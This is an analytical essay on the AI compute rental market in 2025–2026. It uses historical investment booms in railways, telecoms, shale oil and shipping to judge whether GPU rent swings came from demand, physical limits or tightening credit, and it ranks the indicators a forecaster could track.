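The Swiss link also shows how to test whether a queue reflects a large hidden demand. In late 1998 the link was so congested that it was losing data. In December the network tripled the link's capacity, and traffic rose only briefly before returning to its usual growth. If there had been a large hidden demand, the new capacity would have filled quickly. A forecaster can apply the same test to GPUs when a provider opens a large new cluster after months of being sold out, by looking at how long the cluster takes to rent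 out and at what price.

Prices were also falling, with Odlyzko noting rapid declines on transatlantic links by early 2001, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of capacity. Falling prices alone did not prove a glut, because better equipment was making transmission cheaper every year. But falling prices and falling utilisation together should have ruled out Level 3's account.

Orders were the least reliable sign in this boom. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent carriers money to buy their products, so part of their sales depended on their own lending. If a carrier bought $100 million of equipment using a $70 million loan from the manufacturer, the manufacturer would report $100 million of sales. If it then stopped lending, sales to that customer could drop by 70% without any change in the number of people using the network. Duplicate orders like those that misled Cisco distorted the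 figures further. Nvidia's guarantees in 2026 are a milder form of vendor financing, because outside lenders provide the cash.

### What Global Crossing's network was worth

Global Crossing began building a worldwide fibre network in 1997, at first to sell capacity wholesale to other telecom carriers. It had finished its core network by mid-2001, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*), and was in bankruptcy by early 2002.

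The Singapore company ST Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised Global Crossing, which values all its shares at about $407 million. Creditors received the other 38.5%. Bankruptcy had also cut the company's long-term debt and convertible preferred stock from roughly $11 billion at the end of 2001 to $200 million (Converge Digest, 2003). Shares and debt together were therefore worth about $600 million, or 4% of the more than $15 billion that Global Crossing said its network had cost. Feeley quotes that figure from the company, which had reasons to make it large. Even against the $11 billion of debt and preferred stock, the remaining value was only about 6%.

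The network kept working. It had 75,000 customers when it left bankruptcy, and Feeley notes that the cable carried traffic for years afterwards. Lenders and shareholders paid for most of the capacity, and it remained available to users. For forecasting AI progress, the surviving capacity matters more than who lost money, because a wave of neocloud bankruptcies might leave the number of working chips almost unchanged.

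### Shale oil: high prices and reluctant investors

American shale producers showed what happens when the owners of capital decline to expand. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas surveys oil and gas companies in Texas and parts of Louisiana and New Mexico every quarter. Its *Oil and Gas Expansion Accelerates as Outlooks Improve Significantly* (2022) covers the survey of 9–17 March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. Oil then cost about $103 a barrel, and companies said they needed $56 on average to drill a new well profitably.

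At such prices, an oil company would normally drill as fast as it could. In the survey, 59% of executives said the main reason listed producers were holding back was investor pressure to maintain "capital discipline", which means returning cash to shareholders instead of spending it on growth. Another 11% chose environmental, social and governance issues, and only 6% chose government regulation, according to IEEFA's *Shale producers find they have little wiggle room* (2022).

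World Oil's *Oil and gas expansion accelerates as outlooks improve significantly* notes that executives could also choose a lack of access to financing. The published shares of the other answers leave about 9% for that one. So most executives thought shareholders were refusing to let companies spend their own money, and few thought lenders were turning companies away. Loan spreads alone would not have shown this kind of capital shortage.

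The companies' plans fit this explanation. The median large producer expected to raise output by 6% over the year, and a quarter of large producers planned no growth. Small producers, which are less likely to have public shareholders, expected a median of 15%. The price of oil had risen 44% since the previous quarterly survey. Even if all the planned growth was a response to this rise, the one-year supply elasticity would be only about 0.16 for large producers and 0.38 for small ones.

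There are good reasons to doubt that investors alone caused the restraint. Most of the companies surveyed were small, so many executives were explaining the behaviour of their larger rivals. Small producers can also grow faster in percentage terms because a few new wells add a large share to their output. And 41% of executives thought $80 to $99 a barrel would be enough to bring listed producers back to growth. Oil had already passed that level, so they may have expected the restraint to end if prices stayed high.

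Prices further up the supply chain also point to physical limits. The survey's index of prices charged by the companies that supply rigs and crews reached a record. If producers had simply lost interest in drilling, those companies should have had to cut their prices. Supplier deliveries were also getting slower, and only one of 50 service companies reported lower input costs. Executives who answered "other" mostly mentioned shortages of staff, equipment and materials. This evidence suggests that shortages slowed all producers, and that investor pressure helps explain why the largest planned to grow least.

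Signs of physical shortage came early. In the Dallas Fed's survey for the last quarter of 2021, input costs were already rising at a record pace, and 49% of executives said their main goal for 2022 was to increase output, according to Energy Connects' *Oil companies brace for record cost pressures amid rising production and drilling*. Another 13% planned to focus on reducing debt, and some said fewer lenders were willing to deal with them. The survey's index of business activity, the share of companies reporting growth minus the share reporting decline, was 42.6, according to the Dallas Fed's *Oil and Gas Activity Continues Expanding; Cost Pressures Intensify* (2021).

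The index rose to 56.0 in the spring and a record 57.7 in the second quarter of 2022, when World Oil's *Dallas Fed* (2022) also reported worsening delays. The index then fell to 30.3 by the end of the year and 2.1 in early 2023. The Dallas Fed's *Oil and gas expansion stalls amid surging costs and worsening outlooks* (2023) describes this as a stall. Costs and delivery times had therefore pointed to trouble for more than a year while activity was still booming.

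One executive attributed the investors' attitude to the previous boom, when they had put huge sums into shale and found that little value remained once oil prices dropped. If lenders lose heavily on neoclouds, compute rents might rise again in a few years and capital might similarly be slow to return, even though new clusters would clearly be profitable.

### Shipping: high rents that attracted too much capital

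Dry-bulk ships carry cargo such as coal, iron ore and grain. Their owners rent them out at rates that swing widely, so shipping resembles the GPU market more closely than railways do. It also has active markets in new and used ships.

Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, found that when ships earn a lot, used ships become expensive and owners order more new ones. Those who invest at such times later earn low returns. Greenwood and Hanson argue that this happens because owners expect a jump in demand to last longer than it does and don't fully account for the ships their competitors are ordering.

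GPUs can illustrate the second mistake. Suppose ten neoclouds each own 10,000 chips, rents have just risen by 40%, and each company decides to add 3,000 chips. With the illustrative elasticities used earlier (0.5 for demand and 0.2 for supply), one company's expansion would lower rents by only about 4%, so its plan looks safe. If all ten expand, rents fall by about 31%, to slightly below their level before the boom, even if every company was right about demand.

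Delivery times make it worse. Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, studied how construction delays, which lengthen when many owners order at once, affect investment and prices. A long wait for new ships keeps rents high for longer, and high rents bring in more orders before the first ships arrive. With a wait of 12 to 15 months for GPUs, buyers can place several rounds of orders before anyone sees the effect of the first.

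Used prices are a helpful sign because a used ship can earn today's rent, while a new one earns the rent at the time of delivery. If a used ship costs more than a new one, buyers are paying for immediate access and probably expect rents to fall. At the bottom of a shipping recession, used ships can fall close to their scrap value, or even below it, as Haralambides and Thanopoulou (2014) describe. The price of a used GPU server relative to a new one of the same type would be a similar sign, worth recording each month wherever brokers publish it.

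### Which signs turned first

| Boom | Early signs | Late signs |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | Share prices (August 1845); revenue per mile (1846) | Construction spending and dividends (1847); total revenue (a brief dip in 1849) |
| US telecoms | Traffic growth (1997); utilisation (falling while companies still built) | Equipment orders (2001); bankruptcies (2002) |
| US shale oil | Supplier costs and delivery times (by late 2021) | Business activity (peak in mid-2022) |
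| Dry-bulk shipping | Orders for new ships, used ship prices | Rents and returns, once the ships arrive |

Use or revenue per unit of capacity generally began to fall before the totals did. Total railway revenue and total internet traffic kept rising well after the trouble had begun, because they grew along with the network. For AI, the comparable measures per unit of capacity are a chip's rental price multiplied by the share of hours it is rented, and a cloud company's revenue per megawatt of active power. Nvidia's sales and CoreWeave's total revenue are closer to the railways' total revenue.

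Share prices fell first in the railway boom, but they are a poor guide on their own. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier British railway boom, in the 1830s, that was just as speculative but eventually made money for investors, even though its shares had crashed too. At the end of 1841 a railway newspaper conceded that almost any other investment would have paid better, but two years later dividends had risen and investors wanted more lines. A forecaster who had treated the crash as proof of too much capacity would have been wrong.

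Credit conditions gave mixed signals, tightening after railway shares had peaked but not stopping construction. Losses did not keep capital away for good either. Britain added about as much track in another boom in the 1860s as it had in the 1840s, and *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) attributes much of the money to financial innovations and opaque accounting. Anyone tracking only ordinary railway finance would have underestimated how much Britain was about to build.

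### What carries over to AI chips

The arithmetic that exposed the myth of internet traffic doubling every 100 days also applies to AI. Ramp's customers used 27.2% more tokens in mid-November 2026 than a month before. If that rate continued for a year, they would use 18 times as many tokens, which is faster growth than the internet myth claimed. The same customers' spending was on course to grow roughly fourfold. Either figure might turn out to be right, but companies that plan capacity by extending one good month over several years repeat the telecom companies' mistake.

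Like the railway boom, the AI boom involves commitments that fall due later. Railway investors had paid less than 10% of what they had promised, and CoreWeave's customers typically pay 15–25% of a contract up front. The size of these commitments shows how optimistic people were when they signed, and the later payments show whether they can afford them. AI commitments come mainly from companies, some of them very rich, whereas railways depended on private individuals who had to sell shares to raise cash. A squeeze in AI might therefore come from a few large customers at once instead of spreading through thousands of small ones.

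Railway revenue was a better measure of demand than AI revenue is. Passengers paid for tickets out of wages or business income, whereas some AI companies pay for compute with investors' money. Forecasters should give more weight to revenue from customers who don't rely on new investment.

Chips are also easier to switch between users than track. A line between two small towns could earn almost nothing while the main line from London stayed busy, so averages hid the failure of the newer railways. A GPU cluster can serve customers almost anywhere with a good connection. Excess AI capacity should therefore lower rents for similar chips everywhere fairly quickly, although long contracts would delay the fall.

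The largest difference is how long the assets last. If a railway's revenue started at 60% of the forecast and grew by 5% a year, it would reach the forecast after about ten years, with most of the railway's working life still ahead. A GPU would be obsolete by then. But demand for AI compute has been growing much faster than railway traffic did. At 50% a year, the same shortfall would disappear in about 15 months, provided that owners stopped adding chips in the meantime.

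Chips' short lives also hurt lenders. ST Telemedia bought cables with many years of use left, while the buyer of a bankrupt neocloud's three-year-old chips would get much less remaining use. Feeley expects the lasting value to be in sites with a working power connection, which take years to replace, and any surplus to be in chips while power stays scarce. This seems plausible for companies that own their sites, but it helps lenders much less when a neocloud rents its data centres, since the landlord keeps the power connection.

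Accounting can delay the reporting of losses on chips, as it did for railways. Feeley reports that CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years, and that Nebius moved from four years to five in January 2026. For a $50,000 chip, Nebius's change lowers the reported yearly cost from $12,500 to $10,000 without saving any cash. If the chips earn little in their fifth year, the loss appears only at the end. Cash flow after debt payments is a better early sign of trouble than reported profit.

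A glut of chips may not clear quickly through old ones wearing out, because after rapid growth most of the chips are new. If the number of chips has doubled every year and each lasts five years, only about 3% retire in the first year after new purchases stop. About 10% have retired after two years, 23% after three and 48% after four. Most of the correction would come late, unless rents for older chips fell below the cost of power and space and owners switched them off.

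## Diagnosing the shortage of October 2025 to December 2026

The compute rental market went through three phases in these fourteen months. Rents on older chips rose sharply until the spring of 2026. Over the summer and autumn, rents on newer chips rose sharply too, while lenders pulled back from weaker borrowers. From mid-November most rents fell, although the largest clusters reportedly stayed scarce.

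Nobody publishes a reliable count of GPU-hours in use, so a forecaster needs to know how wrong an estimate of quantity can be before the verdict changes. As before, p is the surprise in rent and q the surprise in quantity, both in logs, and ε and η are the elasticities of demand and supply. Demand caused more than half of an unexpected rise in rents if the demand shift, q + εp, is larger than the shortfall in supply, ηp − q. This simplifies to

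- **q > −(ε − η) × p / 2**

With the illustrative elasticities of 0.5 and 0.2, the threshold is −0.15 × p. If rents are 0.40 above the baseline, a lack of supply is the main cause only when GPU-hours in use are more than about 6% below the baseline. When rents fall unexpectedly, p is negative and the threshold is positive. Extra supply caused most of the fall if q is above the threshold, and weaker demand did if q is below it.

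### October 2025 to April 2026: surging demand and dearer servers

The rent baseline for this phase can come from the recent trend in rents. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range for one-year H100 contracts fell from $2.00 in the last quarter of 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025. At that pace, the rent in March 2026 would have been about $1.58. It was $2.35, or 49% higher, so p is 0.40. Many observers had expected a steeper decline, which would make the surprise larger.

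SemiAnalysis's article and its price history date the surge slightly differently. According to the article, one-year rents had passed $2 by late January. The price history gives a range of $1.50 to $2.05 for that month, so only the most expensive deals can have been above $2. The midpoint of the range did not reach $2 until February.

The evidence for demand is strong and doesn't all come from people who sell compute. Anthropic's revenue had nearly tripled in a quarter, and SemiAnalysis adds that ByteDance's video generator Seedance and Google's image generator Nano Banana were using far more tokens as people refined their clips and pictures. Anthropic was also short of compute for customers who were already paying. In a technology blog post, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, Alderson (2026) describes how Anthropic made its subscribers' usage limits run down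 faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when Europeans and Americans are both at work. Anthropic would have had no reason to annoy its customers this way if it had spare chips.

Supply was also below plan because memory prices rose. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory, LPDDR5 and DDR5, were heading for roughly four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Suppose a cluster costs $100 million and earns $33 million a year after running costs for four years, a return of about 12% a year. If higher server prices raise the cost to $115 million and the rent stays the same, the return drops below 6%. An operator facing that return will delay the cluster or cancel it.

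In a delay of this kind, the money was available but the project had become too expensive to be worth it. From outside, this looks like a retreat of capital, since money meant for a cluster is no longer spent on it. SemiAnalysis notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and newer laboratories were raising capital at the time and using it to rent GPUs. The only financial sign of a retreat was the share prices of neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which were near the bottom of their six-to-twelve-month range even as rents soared.

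JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that chipmakers had shipped 10.1 million AI chips in 2025 and would ship 16.3 million in 2026, according to a report in The Information that Parekh quotes. That is about 1.4 million a month in 2026. Suppose 20 million chips were in service when the year began. For supply to be the main cause, about half of the chips due in February and March would have had to come late, which would have left the stock of 24 million short by the threshold of 6%. If a quarter had come late, about 0.7 million would have been missing, or 3%. SemiAnalysis wrote only of "some operators" delaying. In the same weeks, renters also took up most of the remaining spare capacity, which raised the number of GPU-hours in use.

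The timing leaves some doubt. Most of the rise in rents came in February and March, just after server prices jumped. Renters who heard that new clusters would be late had a reason to sign contracts early, so part of the surge in demand may have been a response to the supply problems.

There is perhaps an 85% chance that rising demand drove this phase of the shortage. Expensive memory was the main secondary cause, and almost no evidence suggests that lenders started it.

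### May to early November 2026: rising rents and tighter credit

In May 2026 SpaceX's AI business rented out Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, to Anthropic. The deal moved existing chips from a laboratory that was struggling to use them to one that was short of them, without adding to the world's stock. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that connection delays and mismatched chips had made it hard to link the site to SpaceX's other data centres. Alderson concludes that three explanations for SpaceX's move into renting probably all apply: it wanted revenue before its stock-market listing, there was a real shortage of compute, and it had an advantage in building data centres.

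Anthropic kept leasing more compute. In June it was paying $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1. *Anthropic要跑？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic signed or revised several leases with SpaceX between May and October, and that the bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029, but Anthropic isn't committed to most of it. The periods in which it cannot cancel end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Even if every lease ran until the end of June 2027, Anthropic would owe about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of that total.

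Meanwhile, rents rose on the open market. Ornn's index for the B200 rose 62%, from about $6.10 an hour in late August to about $9.95 on 8 November. These prices are calculated from percentage changes reported by SpaceX资讯. The H200 roughly doubled, from about $3.60 in mid-June to about $7.80 on 11 November, although the June figure may come from a different index. SemiAnalysis now assumes about $12 an hour for a GB300 in its model, compared with $6.75 for a one-year rental in July, though the contract lengths may differ.

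Nvidia gave a similar account on its earnings call of 17 November. Colette Kress said that rents on the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Customers were renewing multi-year leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, at up to twice the original price, according to 中财网. Doubling can't be typical of H100 contracts from 2023, because twice that year's rents would be $5.30 to $6.60, and an H100 cost less than $3 on the spot market in November 2026. A doubled rent is more plausible for an H200, or for a cheap H100 contract from the autumn of 2025, where it would come to about $3.40.

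**Capacity.** The most recent figure is Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It was $115.8 billion, up 20% on the previous quarter and 103% on the year, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a copy of the company's press release. Those rates imply average growth of 19% in each of the three quarters before. Against that trend, q is almost exactly zero.

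The sign test is inconclusive when q is zero, but the formulas still work. For the B200, p is about 0.48, which gives a demand shift of +0.24 and a supply shift of −0.10. Demand then explains about 70% of the rise. Supply would become the main cause if GPU-hours were more than 7% below the baseline. Nvidia's revenue is only a rough guide to GPU-hours. Nvidia's new Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments, and a more expensive product can keep revenue on trend while the number of chips falls behind.

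The evidence hardest to reconcile with a demand-led account comes from Ramp. Its customers' spending on tokens jumped by 42% in July but grew by only 1.5% in August and September together and by 1.65% in October, with the largest customers slowing down first. B200 rents rose fastest in these same months.

Spending is a poor measure of compute when prices are falling. Anthropic's price per million tokens fell from $1.46 in late August to $0.75 in late November, by Ornn's count, so the same budget bought almost twice as many tokens. Kress cited OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, where weekly token use had grown 3.5-fold in three months. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that monthly spending on paid models grew by 40% in October, far more than Ramp found. Ramp covers established companies that buy from two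 suppliers, so it would miss much of the growth among developers who use cheaper models, as well as the large amount of compute that laboratories rent for training.

**The case for a physical limit.** Memory remained scarce. Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly through multi-year orders for memory. A company makes such commitments when it expects a part to stay hard to get. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs had also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next financial year. Rents fit a memory shortage too, since the rent of the memory-rich H200 doubled while the H100's barely moved ($2.63 an hour in May and $2.74 in mid-October, on what is probably the same index). But a shift in demand towards larger models, which need more memory, would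 produce the same gap.

The gap between the two chips is harder to explain by a credit squeeze, in which companies rented because they could no longer borrow to buy. Some of those companies would have settled for H100s, so the H100's rent should have risen noticeably, but it hardly rose.

Credit did affect who received the chips. Kress said that Nvidia charges all customers the same price and, when allocating scarce products, checks whether the data centre can take delivery and whether the project is funded. It also asks some customers without an investment-grade rating whether they have already found users for the compute. A neocloud that lost its loan would therefore get lower priority, and its chips would go to a customer with cash. Total shipments would stay the same, but fewer chips would reach the companies that offer short rentals, so short-term rents would rise.

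Demand was probably the main cause of this phase too, though this is less certain than for the spring. Reasonable probabilities for the main cause are 60% for demand, 25% for physical limits and 15% for a withdrawal of capital. For short rentals to companies without a strong backer, the probability for a withdrawal of capital is higher, perhaps one in three.

### From mid-November: most rents fall

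| Chip | Peak on Ornn's index | Rent on 23 November | Change from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | About $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | −24% |
| H200 | About $7.80 (11 November) | $6.53 | −16% |
| B200 | About $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | −9% |

The rise in rents since August had squeezed companies that rent chips to sell tokens. Even after its fall, the B200's rent was 48% higher than in late August, while the price of Anthropic's tokens had halved. A company whose token prices fell as much, and whose rented B200s produced no more tokens than before, would earn only 35% as much per dollar of rent as in August. Better software makes up for some of this, and many companies that rent chips sell open models at prices of their own. Still, a gap this large had to close through much more efficient use of chips, higher token prices or lower rents.

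Part of the fall reversed quickly. In the week to 28 November, H200 rents rose 14.7% and B200 rents 4.7%, while B300 rents fell a further 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes. Average rents at providers other than the hyperscalers were higher in November than in October because the peaks came early in November.

#### What SpaceX and Anthropic did

Most of the news about SpaceX's price cut and Anthropic's departure comes from an unpublished note that SemiAnalysis sent to institutional clients on 24 November. The Information quoted its remark about "signs of a broader pricing cooldown", and the Chinese newswire Cailianshe reported the figures that other outlets then repeated. *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, points out that neither company had confirmed the note's claims at the time and that Anthropic's reasons for leaving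 were unclear. Half a dozen articles therefore count as one source, in addition to any later comments by Musk.

According to the note, SpaceX's new price for small Blackwell clusters was 20% to 35% below the old one of $15–15.50 an hour. Musk later effectively confirmed the cut by explaining that prices for small clusters were falling. Ornn's index had dropped before SpaceX acted, although Parekh called SpaceX the first canary in the mine. SpaceX's old price was 5% to 8% above the index for the B300 in mid-October, but the index then fell, and by 23 November the old price would have been about 40% above it. If SpaceX's Blackwell chips are comparable to the B300, its cut followed a fall in the market price.

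The note also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was offering them to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. That is 23% below the spot rate of $6.53, but the offer is for a very large cluster to be delivered later, and both features normally lower the price. The price is also well above what an H200 rented for in June. At $5 an hour the whole cluster would bring in about $180 million a month, or 6% of what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX each month from December. Anthropic may be replacing old chips with the newer ones that SpaceX is delivering.

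A separate rumour, easily confused with the note, concerned all of Anthropic's leases. On 11 November posts on X claimed that Anthropic had told bank analysts it would not extend its contracts with SpaceX beyond the middle of 2027. 字母榜 calls the posts unconfirmed. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), which draws on the technology site Wccftech, attributes the claim to Anthropic's executives. Musk replied that he would gladly take the compute back, and later said Anthropic had told him it would very probably rent much more. Both companies were nearing a date when either could leave or renegotiate. Anthropic benefits from appearing ready to leave, and SpaceX benefits from its chips appearing to be in demand, so neither version deserves much weight until a filing settles the matter.

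#### What the export curbs did

In November the American Commerce Department published a rule that stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in South-East Asia. SemiAnalysis expects the rule to bring more chips to the United States. EconoTimes reported on 28 November that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026) reports that Nvidia now requires new overseas cloud contracts to reserve at least 51% of service for non-Chinese customers. An AI system wrote that article, so the claim needs a better source.

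The curbs' effect on the sign test depends on which market the forecaster is studying. For the United States, servers that would have gone to Malaysia or Thailand are extra supply. Worldwide, the number of chips stays the same but a group of customers has lost the right to rent them, so the curbs reduce demand. EconoTimes also reports that the curbs could delay new models from Chinese developers Z.AI and Moonshot AI, which suggests those companies have lost compute they were counting on.

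The curbs came too late to have started the decline, though traders may have anticipated them. Rents for the B300 peaked in mid-October and rents for the other two chips peaked in the second week of November, but Nvidia's request to hold shipments became public in late November. The redirected servers could push rents down further in early 2027.

#### Small clusters and large ones

On 28 November Musk wrote that rents were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising, sometimes significantly, for large clusters with the fast connections that training requires. He added that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) cautions that his remark about higher prices applies to tightly connected clusters, not to every large deployment.

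Such a split makes technical sense. Chips training a large model exchange results constantly, so ten separate clusters of 5,000 GPUs cannot do the work of one cluster of 50,000. A startup that resells 500 spare GPUs adds to the supply of small clusters but doesn't help a laboratory train a large model. Serving a finished model to users is easier to spread over many sites, and the surplus seems to have appeared in this part of the market.

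However, the only evidence of rising prices for large clusters is Musk's word, and no public index covers clusters of that size. SpaceX's average rent would rise as it delivered newer and more expensive chips to Anthropic, even if the price of every chip stayed the same. The H200 cluster also fits poorly with his claim, because SpaceX was reportedly offering it below the spot rate even though, at 50,000 GPUs, it is ten times his dividing line. The cluster may lack the fast connections, or age may matter as much as size.

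Musk has a large stake in the answer. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting out AI compute. It needs large tenants because it plans to grow from 2.5–3 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2026 to about 13 a year later. At about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, the extra 10 gigawatts would power nearly 5 million GPUs, a fifth of the AI chips that JPMorgan expects chipmakers to ship in 2027. The Japanese bank Nomura estimates that 20% to 40% of Nvidia's large NVL72 racks will go to Musk next year.

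#### More supply or weaker demand?

The answer depends first on the baseline. Rents at the end of November were still far above what anyone would have predicted in late August, but clearly lower than expected at the start of November, when SemiAnalysis's model still projected rising rents. The start of November is the useful baseline for explaining the turn.

For the B300, the fall from mid-October gives p = −0.27, so extra supply is the main cause if GPU-hours in use were more than about 4% above their expected path. No company has published its capacity or sales for this period. Nvidia will probably report its results for the quarter in late February 2027, and CoreWeave will probably publish its annual report at about the same time.

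The available figures on use are mixed. Paid use of AI models grew by 79% between October and November, but the average price fell by 39%, so spending grew by only 8%, down from 40% the month before. This suggests that the number of tokens grew strongly while the money to pay for compute grew much more slowly. On the supply side, GB300 clusters had been arriving all year. In the spring, SemiAnalysis had named them as one of three things to watch, along with the shortage of advanced chips and memory and the growth of the laboratories' revenue. Rent has fallen most for the B300, the Blackwell chip with the most recent arrivals.

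The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in the server market in recent weeks. If chips or memory still limited every buyer, sellers would not have unsold servers. The servers may have lacked buyers because neoclouds could not get loans, because fewer customers wanted to rent, or because the export curbs had stranded machines built for South-East Asia. Any of these would reduce orders for servers, and any rise in rents from lost loans would not appear until well into 2027.

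There is little sign so far that owners are in distress. The recorded price cuts come from SpaceX, which had just borrowed $40 billion, and from startups with spare capacity. Neoclouds without long contracts are more exposed than either, because they depend on high spot rents and old chips to repay their loans.

New supply is somewhat more likely than weaker demand to have been the main cause of the fall, with odds of perhaps 55 to 45. The February figures could easily move this estimate by twenty points. The acute shortage had ended for small clusters by early December, but probably not for large ones.

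### Who said what, and what they had to gain

| Who | Claim | Interest | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Rents more likely to keep rising (spring); a cooldown (24 November) | Sells research and arranges rentals | Both fit the indexes at the time |
| Nvidia | Old chips are renting for more and demand exceeds supply (17 November) | Sells chips and guarantees rents | True since launch, but leaves out the B300's fall since October |
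| Musk | Small clusters cheaper, large ones more expensive (28 November) | Rents out large clusters | Indexes support only the first part |
| Eric Glyman, Ramp | Cheaper tokens no longer raise total spending | Sells software that helps companies control spending | Fits August to October, less so mid-November |
| A Goldman Sachs trading head | Oversupply is the biggest medium-term risk | Earns money when clients trade | Too early to test |

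SemiAnalysis has the best record of these. Its spring forecast was right for about seven months, and it changed its view within weeks of the turn, even though many of its clients own shares that fall when rents do. It still expects new Blackwell projects to earn good returns at $12 an hour for a GB300, and it doesn't think the price cut will slow SpaceX's expansion in 2027.

Musk's statement that rents on small clusters were falling is more credible than his statement that rents on large clusters were rising, because his lenders and shareholders want to hear that rents are rising. But he may also have had a motive to say that small clusters were getting cheaper. Neoclouds compete with SpaceX for small customers, and in October he had predicted that most of the 200 or so neoclouds would die or merge. Low prices for small clusters would make that more likely.

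Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next financial year from 70% to about 75%. Kress said the company had considered how much it could supply, how durable its customers' demand was and whether they had secured funding and data centres. The forecast therefore includes a judgement about credit, and Nvidia has guaranteed part of that credit.

Other sellers agreed with Nvidia. Jeff Clarke, the chief operating officer of the server maker Dell, said the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026, as Dell raised its forecast of earnings per share by 16%. That forecast rests on orders, which were a late sign in earlier booms. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said demand was still growing faster than the industry could build, in the same week that CoreWeave's bonds were at a record low. He could be right despite the low bond price, because bondholders care less about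 how many customers want compute than about whether customers' rent will cover CoreWeave's debts when the current contracts run out.

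## Weighing the indicators and turning them into a forecast

In early December 2026 the indicators were mixed. Paid use of AI models was growing fast, rents on newer chips were below their peaks, and some banks had become reluctant to lend. The weight an indicator deserves depends mainly on how differently it behaves when demand is rising and when capital is retreating. One that moves the same way in both cases does little to identify the cause of a shortage, even if it is published daily.

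### Ranking the indicators

The table ranks the indicators from most to least useful for finding the cause of a shortage. The ranking is a judgement, based first on whether an indicator behaves differently under the three causes, then on how fast it is and how hard it is to manipulate.

| Indicator | Demand-led | Financing-led | Physical limit | Speed | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
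| Loan terms for weak and strong borrowers with the same chips | Gap steady or narrower | Gap widens, weak borrowers get no offers | Gap mostly steady | Weeks to months | Hard, but few terms are public |
| Chip lead times | Longer | Shorter | Longer if chips are short, shorter if power is | Monthly | Moderate, since sellers quote them |
| Powered but unfunded sites | Few | More | Few | Quarterly | Moderate, since owners want buyers |
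| Cancelled orders | Few | More, after failed loans | Few until chips arrive, then duplicates | Months | Easy to hide |
| Rent relative to chip price | Up, then flat as chip prices follow | Up | Flat if chips are short, up if power is | Monthly | Hard |
| Paid token use | Above trend | On trend or below | On trend or below | Weekly | Hard, but a few customers dominate |
| Short rents relative to long ones | Short rents jump first | Unclear | Short rents stay high | Monthly | Moderate |
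| Old-chip rents | Up | Up after about a year, down if renters lose funding | Up | Daily | Moderate |
| Utilisation | Full | Full, unless renters lose funding | Full | Weekly, where published | Easy, since idle rented chips count |
| Waitlists | Longer | Longer | Longer | Daily | Very easy, since joining is free |

Comparing what two borrowers with the same chips pay for loans removes much of the effect of factors unrelated to lenders' willingness to lend. When the Federal Reserve raises rates, both loans cost more and the gap between them stays the same. By October 2026, according to Feeley, lenders were asking whether a borrower could repay from something other than compute. Lenders who apply that test will finance one owner of B300s and refuse another. Weak borrowers always pay more, so only changes in the gap matter.

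The gap also has other causes. McNulty points out that a cluster's value depends on how well its engineers run it, which lenders cannot see. Growing doubts about collateral would therefore hurt weak borrowers most. Interest rates and advance rates also don't capture all of the change in lending terms. Reuters reported that in November lenders were looking harder at operational deadlines and at the conditions that let large customers cut or end their contracts. A forecaster should note such clauses whenever a filing discloses them.

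Rent relative to chip price is easiest to track as a payback time. A $50,000 chip that rents for $3 an hour around the clock earns back its price in about 23 months, before running costs. If the rent rises to $5 and the chip's price stays the same, the payback time drops to 14 months, and something other than the price of chips must be stopping people from buying more of them. If the chip's price also rises, to $83,000, the payback time is still about 23 months, and the bottleneck is probably chip production.

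Powered but unfunded sites take more work to count. *AI data centers*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Its data can show which sites are ready, but a forecaster has to search company filings to find out whether they have a loan or a chip order. Claims by landowners need care. Musk's October remark about closed debt markets was a reply to the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had written about stranded compute in 2027 and owns land with a power connection.

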